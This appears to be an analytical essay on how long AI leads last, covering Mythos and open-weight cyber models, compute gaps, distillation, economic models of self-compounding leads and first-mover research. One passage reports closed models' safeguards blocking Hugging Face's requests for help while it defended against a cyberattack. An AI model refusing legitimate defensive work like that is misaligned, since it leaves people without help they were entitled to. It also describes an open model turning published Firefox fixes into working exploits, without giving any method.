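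Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A June executive order also called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so officials apparently thought this lead was worth protecting. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, seemed less hopeful. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes their late-June warning to mean that they no longer thought it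 possible to restrict such abilities to benign users.

Defenders gained something from the head start. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said Mythos and other frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's security chief praised Mythos for scanning code faster and helping experienced staff reduce false alarms.

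It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos. Anthropic had given the project up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The best evidence for this comes from curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it. Mythos was probably a large advance in writing exploits and a smaller one in finding flaws, which is the ability defenders mostly need.

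Restricting the best models can also hurt defenders outside the chosen group. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face, an AI company, turned to closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack. Their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models instead.

Scores on Epoch's cybersecurity index, from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, show how the lead ended:

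| Model | Access | Released (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | April | 165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | August | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Closed | By October | 171 |

OpenAI had therefore passed Mythos Preview within about six months at most. No open-weight model on the index had quite caught up by mid-October, although some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and promised to release its weights about two weeks after that, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Closed models had passed its score of 160 in April. If Z.ai kept to its timetable, the gap was four to five months when the weights came out. Lee and Barry's figure of six to seven months is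 the same gap measured in October.

A follower can do damage without matching the leader. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox, and it turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had been using Mythos to secure its software. Finding flaws early is worth much less to anyone who distributes updates slowly once attackers can work backwards from the fix.

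### What shortens a lead

It is unclear whether the general gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. That seems unlikely if open models are improving quickly partly by copying the leader.

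Copying probably helps explain why the American lead is short. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese ones. Heffernan reports that the institute expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, but puts the actual lead at about 6.5 and estimates that distillation recovers roughly half the gap. China's embassy called the distillation accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. The institute's estimate of distillation's effect is hard to verify, since Chinese engineers who made better use of scarce chips would also shorten the lead.

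Stealing a model's weights would be faster, because the thief would have the leader's system that same day, though they would still need the chips to run it.

Followers can also make large gains with widely known methods. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model's success to scaling up familiar ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it further on more tasks. By the company's own figures, the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai said the model's cybersecurity skills had improved faster than expected, so a rival may close a militarily important gap partly by accident.

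Falling costs also help followers by letting more people use what the leader had a few years ago. Mozilla found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) to about $0.40 over the three years to 2026. But an open-weight model at the frontier is still expensive to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips, so a small armed group could download the model but, unlike a Chinese cloud company, couldn't do much with it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

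### What could lengthen it

The leader's largest measured advantage is in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. H100 equivalents compare peak speeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so they are only a rough guide to what the chips achieve in practice.

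These numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, not figures from Huawei. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. It estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. The estimated cooling capacity of 286 megawatts is plausible because the site has a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Epoch AI expects the site to grow by about 74% by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow too.

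Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre using Huawei's chips would do about 40% as much work with the same power supply. Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Huawei's output of computing power will rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 1%.

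These ratios are very large, yet the gap between the models is only three to seven months, so extra computing power seems to lengthen the lead surprisingly little. Sixteen is four doublings, so the Institute for Progress's 13 months before distillation would make each doubling worth about three months, if the relationship is that simple. On those assumptions, chip sales that halved the American advantage would shorten the lead by about three months, or by about six weeks after accounting for distillation. The sales can be large enough to matter. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

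Secrecy also protects a lead because nobody can distil a model whose answers they never see, but the leader loses sales by withholding its model. In November 2026, OpenAI chose to give up some secrecy when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. He admitted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p, so a lower loss means better predictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

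Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that ability is improving seven times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI made little progress by this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though better training after pretraining was greatly improving its models. The test set was also small, and it is hard to compare models that divide text into tokens differently. The record is still strong evidence that something sped up and that OpenAI has an internal model well ahead of the ones it sells.

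AI itself may be part of the reason. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If agents could do 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast.

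METR has also investigated Anthropic from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings that capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis in the public version. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

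This is the best evidence so far for a lead that compounds, but it shows only that a leader can speed itself up. Followers may speed up too, because they can buy access to the leaders' public models or use open-weight ones. To find out whether they do, METR would need enough access to Moonshot or DeepSeek to run a similar investigation there.

### From months to power

Suppose the follower is 8 points behind, as in Edwards and Emberson's average, and the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, so the gap is four months. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. Six months later the follower is 20 points behind, but the leader passed the follower's current score only five months ago. The lead has grown from four months to five, while the gap in points is two and a half times as large as it was. The reverse can happen when progress slows. A leader who tracks only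 the lead in months could miss the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

A gap measured in months gives a rough deadline. Most of these estimates fall between three and ten months, so a plan that works only while rivals lack some released ability should probably finish within half a year. No comparable record exists for abilities that a company keeps secret.

The look-back gap also doesn't show how much AI each side can run. If two countries had identical models, the gap would be zero, but the one with 14 times the computing power could run many more copies for weapons design or hacking. Revenue can be just as lopsided. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to AI models, were open-weight in August 2026, yet closed providers had taken 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. Those figures are almost a year apart,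 but they suggest that a follower can attract many users long before it earns much of the revenue.

For many purposes, a model only has to be good enough for a particular job. The research firm RedMonk, cited by @IT, thinks open models reached that point for practical work between April and July 2026. An attacker who can already turn a published Firefox fix into an exploit for $1,000 gains little from a better model if the target hasn't installed the update. But against a well-defended target, a few months of progress could decide whether the attack works.

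## Economic models of a lead that grows by itself

Measurements of past gaps can't show whether a lead will start to grow by itself. In February 2026 Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, published a model of the conditions under which it would. The model gives one economy a head start over another, lets the source of that head start fade, and traces how the gap between them changes. The leader has a decisive economic advantage only if the gap keeps growing by itself. Sytsma does not claim that such a leader could coerce the follower or would stay ahead forever.

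### Four gaps and three loops

Sytsma splits the leader's advantage into four gaps. The technology gap is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, human or AI. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI, and the capital gap covers all other productive equipment. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the two economies are equal, and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a tenfold advantage becomes a hundredfold one. If investment responds quickly and costs the same in both economies, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

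The technology gap, Δx, changes according to this equation:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λΔx + βΔz

The left side is the yearly change in the gap. On the right, φ is the head start, a temporary advantage from outside the model, such as better research institutes. The term λΔx is the effect of the gap's current size on that yearly change, and βΔz is what the leader learns from using more AI than the follower. Δz is the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap, since nobody can learn from AI they lack the chips to run.

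Most of the argument depends on λ. When λ is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower and the gap closes, halving in about five years at −0.14. A positive λ means that better AI helps the leader build better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma considers, Δx doubles every 17 months even without the other terms. A leader whose technology was ten times as good as the follower's would have a hundredfold advantage less than a year and a half later.

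The other two loops can work even while knowledge leaks. In the deployment flywheel, using AI produces data and experience that improve it, and people use it more as it improves. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 20% a year without the flywheel. With it, the gaps can grow if β multiplied by the strength with which better technology increases deployment exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Values of 0.25 for both would be enough.

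The flywheel stalls when the leader runs out of chips, but reinvestment in hardware can then keep the lead growing. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it deploy more AI, learn more from it and earn more. A hardware shortage can end up protecting the leader, even though it seems to hold the leader back, if the follower can't afford the hardware it needs.

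### 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows the right values for most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 races, each lasting 20 years. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the races and slowly in the other half. The table gives the fast result first in each pair.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
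|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 33.8% / 37.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 27.0% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 22.8% / 34.4% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 16.4% / 21.4% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

With a hundredfold income gap, a leader that put 10% of its income into AI hardware would spend in one year what the follower's whole economy produces in ten. Of the 2,024 races that reached this gap, 1,942, or 96%, had a positive λ. Hardware reinvestment accounts for 80 of the others and the flywheel for two. In the companion essay, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

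About 20% of the races converged whatever the head start. This result comes from the model's equations and is not evidence about AI, because the equations are linear and so the parameters alone determine whether a gap grows or shrinks. In reality, a very large gap might make copying more rewarding. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a runaway lead would eventually stop growing, though it would be very large.

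The table's head starts of 3 to 24 months also differ from leads in the usual sense, because they are periods during which φ and similar outside advantages push the economies apart. With φ at 0.5, the middle of its range, a three-month head start by itself makes the leader's technology about 13% better, and a 24-month one makes it 2.7 times as good. The 12-month row therefore doesn't correspond to Trump's "at least a year".

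### What the percentages mean

Most of the divergence in the last column comes from the range Sytsma chose for λ, so the column doesn't show that extreme dominance has a roughly even chance of happening. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62% of the draws. Those draws assume an intelligence explosion before the race begins, and within Sytsma's ranges any positive λ makes the gap diverge.

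Readers with a different view of λ can still use the results. About 2,500 of the 4,000 races should have had a positive λ, which implies that roughly 78% of those races reached the hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the rest. A reader who gives an explosion a one-in-ten chance but accepts everything else in the model should expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of races instead of 51%.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself the product of several guesses. Sytsma starts with an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and uses four. Software now improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, so a fourfold pace would add 3 × 1.4. The calculation then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25,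 or about 0.53. People who expect leads to erode would dispute the quarter. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1.

The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. It gives a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year, but λ multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the simulated explosion is faster than the underlying estimate supports.

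Even the fastest leakage in Sytsma's range takes 2.3 years to halve the technology gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap every month, which halves it in six and a half months. A follower six months behind then needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Those numbers are illustrative too, and they describe frontier AI, which probably spreads faster than the technology of a whole economy. But if knowledge leaked that quickly in Sytsma's model, hardware reinvestment could rarely keep a lead growing.

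Some evidence points towards an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces. If the value is above 1, fully automated research would speed itself up despite diminishing returns, and the central estimates for three subfields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9. If the value stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, the data are thin, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent this acceleration. The estimates also concern one developer's own pace, whereas λ depends on how much of the gain the follower doesn't share, which no one has measured.

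The word "decisive" overstates the outcome of many of the races. Between 16% and 38% of them diverged without reaching the hundredfold mark, and in those the leader ended up only 30% richer on average. Over 20 years, that is a growth advantage of about 1.3% a year, and two ordinary economies could differ by that much without anyone calling the richer one dominant.

### When the follower fights back

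Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. The strongest version averted 92.8% of the hundredfold outcomes without an explosion, but only 11.5% of those with one. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and procurement rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. At full strength, it averted 19.3% of the hundredfold outcomes without an explosion and 0.8% of those with one.

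The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 races, and the 11.5% partly reflects how mild "strong" denial is, since it subtracts just 0.06 from a λ that can be as high as 0.5. A follower that sabotaged data centres might reduce λ by more. But it is unclear from the model how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such controls.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the explosion cases, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early enough. It fits the cases without an explosion less well, because there strong denial was nearly as effective after a moderate delay, while weak denial at the fivefold mark averted only 30%.

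### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes a similar case with a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects that with AGI, an economy would grow faster as it got larger, because its output could buy more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output.

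Davidson's illustration uses the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose k = 1 and one economy starts at 2 and another at 1. When the first has grown fivefold, to 10, the second has reached only 1.67. The first economy's lead has grown from twofold to sixfold, although both economies follow the same formula.

But countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. Davidson therefore says the leader needs more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. America and its allies already have more than half. On this argument, a leader that drove its allies away could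 lose the economic contest even if it kept the best AI.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. AI labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would build the new robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales, which would make the country poorer for a while. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort against diffusion. The most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls, whereas selling H200s to China loosens them.

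In the essay's LessWrong discussion thread, *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that technology would spread too slowly to matter. If the leader's economy ran at 100 times normal speed, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that the foreigners would have AI too. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind would be far slower at research during an explosion in AI capabilities, and Davidson accepted that copying might then come too late. They still disagreed about factories. Davidson thinks that a software explosion must eventually run out, and that followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years after that to multiply, the followers could catch up.

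Existing suppliers also have some power. ASML, a Dutch company, has a strong monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo expected the leader's AI to find a way around ASML, provided that nobody attacked the leader or imposed a tight embargo. Few governments would be likely to accept that condition. Davidson's essay leaves out military intervention.

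Outgrowing a rival might not be enough to dominate it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's. The United States dominates neither country, largely because both have nuclear weapons.

### Weak links

Both arguments also hold only if AI can do nearly every kind of work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest task limits total output even if every other task is unlimited. In their simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks limiting output.

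Sytsma considers imperfect substitution in an appendix and finds that decisive advantage remains possible. But in the appendix, the deployment gap carries over almost fully into the income gap once AI is abundant. That is true only if plentiful AI can make up for scarce human labour. Otherwise, extra AI adds less and less to the income gap.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on past automation, so their dates will be too late if AI takes over tasks faster than ever before. Weak links hold back the follower as well as the leader. They give more reason to expect a lead to compound slowly than to expect it never to compound, though a slow start gives rivals more time to copy the leader.

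### Signs of compounding

A leader would want to know early whether its lead will grow by itself, but Sytsma's illustrative races suggest that this will be difficult to tell. The races all follow the same path while the head start lasts. Afterwards, the gap collapses towards parity in some and keeps growing in others. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of a self-sustaining lead while an outside cause, such as export controls on chips, is still pushing the two sides apart. Continued widening after that cause had weakened would be stronger evidence.

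To watch for an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of research contributions and how fast algorithms improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, and warns that no real-time early-warning system exists. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. To judge its lead, a leader would need the same figures for its rival.

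If the flywheel is at work, models should improve fastest in the fields where the leader has the most users, and rivals with fewer users should fail to match them there. If hardware reinvestment is at work, income from AI should pay for a growing share of the leader's new data centres, and its advantage in computing power should widen. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will gain slightly on Nvidia, which is weak evidence against the reinvestment loop.

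## How first movers have fared in markets and in the spread of technologies

Sytsma's feedback loops exist only in a simulation, but researchers have studied how real companies fared after opening new markets. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants told firms to be first. In *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) asked what a firm gains by being first.

"First-Mover Advantages," a 1988 paper by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, identifies three sources of lasting advantage. A pioneer can keep its technology ahead, through patents or because its costs fall as it gains experience. It can take scarce assets, such as raw materials, before rivals arrive. It can also benefit from switching costs, such as the time a customer would spend retraining staff on another product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more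 valuable as more people use it.

Latecomers have advantages too. They can free-ride on what the pioneer spent on research and on educating customers, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works. When technology shifts, they may be able to enter with a better product while inertia keeps the pioneer tied to its old factories and products. In a later handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery (2012) cite a finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs, and that rivals had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. They also advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

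### The pioneers that disappeared

In many early studies, pioneers did better than later entrants. Several used PIMS, a database in which companies described their own business units. In two of these studies, pioneers held 29% of their markets on average, while late entrants held 12% in consumer goods and 15% in industrial goods.

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) points out that the database suffered from survivor bias. It included only surviving companies, so the average market share for pioneers left out those that had failed and had a share of zero. The companies also classified themselves, and 52% said they were among the pioneers, sometimes including several competitors in the same market. A successful firm can easily believe it was first if the firms that came before it have disappeared.

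Golder and Tellis used accounts written when the markets were new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. In 36 of the categories, they could compare the first firm to sell the product with the "early leader", the firm with the largest market share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
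| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers did. In the post-war markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

Survivor bias explains about half of the gap between the old estimate of pioneers' average market share, roughly 30%, and the new one of 10%, since the pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%. It also undermines the use of a well-known list as evidence that pioneers have an advantage. Of the 25 brands on the list that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. This is good evidence that leadership can last in a mature market, but the list doesn't show which companies entered first. Kodak, one of the 19, entered the camera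 market in 1888, almost 50 years after the first cameras went on sale.

Golder and Tellis selected pioneers by date but early leaders by success, which partly explains why the early leaders had a low failure rate. A company that decides to wait won't necessarily become an early leader, so testing whether waiting is a good strategy would also require counting the firms that waited and then failed.

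The results also depend on how one defines a market. Golder and Tellis name 3M's Thermofax as the pioneer in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis reasonably reply that if the categories are narrow enough, every market leader counts as a pioneer, and no evidence could count against the theory of first-mover advantage.

### Market share is not profit

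VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, examined whether studies' methods affected their findings about first-mover advantage. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. Tests that avoided all the questionable methods found one no more often than expected by chance.

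They also found little evidence that survivor bias mattered, which seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. But they looked at whether a test found an advantage, whereas Golder and Tellis measured how large the pioneers' market shares were. Leaving out pioneers that failed could exaggerate an advantage that the test would have found anyway.

First movers' advantage in market share is fairly well established. *Order of Market Entry* (Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban, 1995) reports that for packaged consumer goods and anti-ulcer drugs, the nth firm to enter gets about 1/√n of the pioneer's share, or about 71% for the second entrant and 58% for the third. The rule doesn't fit every market. Among money market funds, first movers had an average market share of 29.2%, second movers 19.2% and third movers only 5.7%, while the rule would give third movers about 17%.

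*Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that pioneers earn higher profits than later entrants for about 12 to 14 years, then lower profits because their costs are higher. Pioneers could keep their profit advantage if they had patents and a strong market position, and if customers learned little about the alternatives.

Whether pioneers keep an advantage also depends on the market. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared industrial firms and found that 184 pioneers survived better than 298 early followers in markets for incremental innovations, but that 55 pioneers survived no better than 101 early followers in markets for really new products. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a study of European mobile phone companies in which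 the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

Samsung stayed ahead through several such changes. It was first with successive generations of memory chips, earned high profits on each one before rivals caught up, and used those profits to reach the next generation first. This is probably the best commercial precedent for what a leading AI company hopes to do.

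After almost four decades, Lieberman himself concluded that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks industry giants should usually aim to be fast followers, while small startups have little choice but to pioneer.

### Countries that adopted best

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy fastest gets the largest rise in productivity, whether or not it invented the technology. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other new technologies. Most other theories of how technology changes the balance of power focus on which country dominates the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but on Ding's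 account the United States moved ahead because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across American manufacturing.

Japan in the 1980s is the case closest to today's worries. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers feared Japan would become the leading economic power because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan never did, which suggests that dominance in new industries is not decisive. Ding argues that computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, partly because American universities trained so many people in computer science. Japan computerised its service industries much less thoroughly. The benefits took a long time to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity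 boom came only in the 1990s.

In the journal roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang offers a simpler explanation than Ding's, that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its whole economy reached 71% of America's. These figures can't use the same measure. Ding estimates that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so with 85% of the income per head its economy would have been about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to overtake the United States in total output, and the case is weaker evidence for Ding than it first appears. But population doesn't explain why Japan grew by less than 1% a year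 from 1990 to 2019. Kang blames a failure to reform the economy, which differs from Ding's explanation but is compatible with it.

Daniel Drezner raises the more practical problem that analysts can't reliably identify a general-purpose technology until it has spread, which takes decades. Ding's theory is therefore more useful for explaining past winners than for guiding a government now. But if Ding is right and AI behaves like electricity, a six-month lead at the frontier should matter much less than how well a country uses AI over the next twenty years. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to use AI well, because its AI skills were more widely spread. China's "AI Plus" targets for the use of agents and devices look like an attempt to change that.

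### Which advantages AI companies have

It isn't obvious who the first mover in AI was. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five years later. In Golder and Tellis's terms, Google was an inventor and OpenAI looks more like an early leader, which is the stronger position.

Of the mechanisms that Lieberman and Montgomery describe, control of scarce assets seems the strongest in AI. A company that has secured chips, memory and electricity can keep them from competitors for a while. But chips, unlike a mine or a good shop site, lose value as better ones come out, and several American companies have very large numbers of them. Scarcity may therefore protect the American lead over China more than it protects any one company's lead over the others.

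Technological leadership is harder to keep. In AI, distillation and widely known training methods let followers free-ride on the leader's work, and the leader changes often. Mythos Preview stayed ahead of OpenAI's models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index for about six months at most. Few earlier markets moved this fast. A study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that competitors took an average of nearly 33 years to enter a new product's market around 1900, but 3.4 years when the product was introduced between 1967 and 1986.

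Switching costs are low for many developers. On OpenRouter they can choose among models from many companies, and by August 2026 most of the popular ones were open-weight. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model during a cyberattack. Switching is probably harder for a business that has built its agents, records and security checks around one system. Network effects also look weaker than in social media, where people join because their friends have. A chatbot is about as useful to someone whether or not their friends use it, unless its maker learns enough from its users to improve it.

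This competition has cut the price of a given level of ability so fast that a company can't charge much for long once others have matched its model. Yet closed providers were taking almost all of OpenRouter's revenue in mid-2025, so customers evidently pay a good deal for the best model while it is the best. The leader's position resembles Samsung's at the start of each chip generation, and it could stay ahead if its profits pay for the next model in time.

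### What the spending says about belief

Leaders of technology companies have mostly described their enormous spending on AI data centres as a choice between the risks of investing too little and too much, so the spending does not by itself show that they expect a lasting advantage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater, and that the infrastructure would be useful in any case. In September 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too cautious carried the higher risk.

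A company can rationally bet on a decisive lead without thinking that one is likely. If it spends $100 billion for a chance at a position worth $1 trillion, the bet is worth making when the chance of success is above 10%. If the company could recover half of the money by using the data centres for something else, a chance above 5% would be enough. Golder and Tellis suggested a similar reason why firms rush to be first even though most pioneers don't come to lead their markets.

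Spending on chips is also consistent with Lieberman's advice to follow quickly, because a fast follower needs chips too. Selling AI far below cost for years to win customers would be better evidence that a company expects those customers to stay, because the strategy is profitable only if they do.

A bet that makes sense for one company can still be a poor one for all of them together. If five companies each think they have a 40% chance of winning a prize that only one can win, their estimates add up to 200%, but their average chance is at most 20%.

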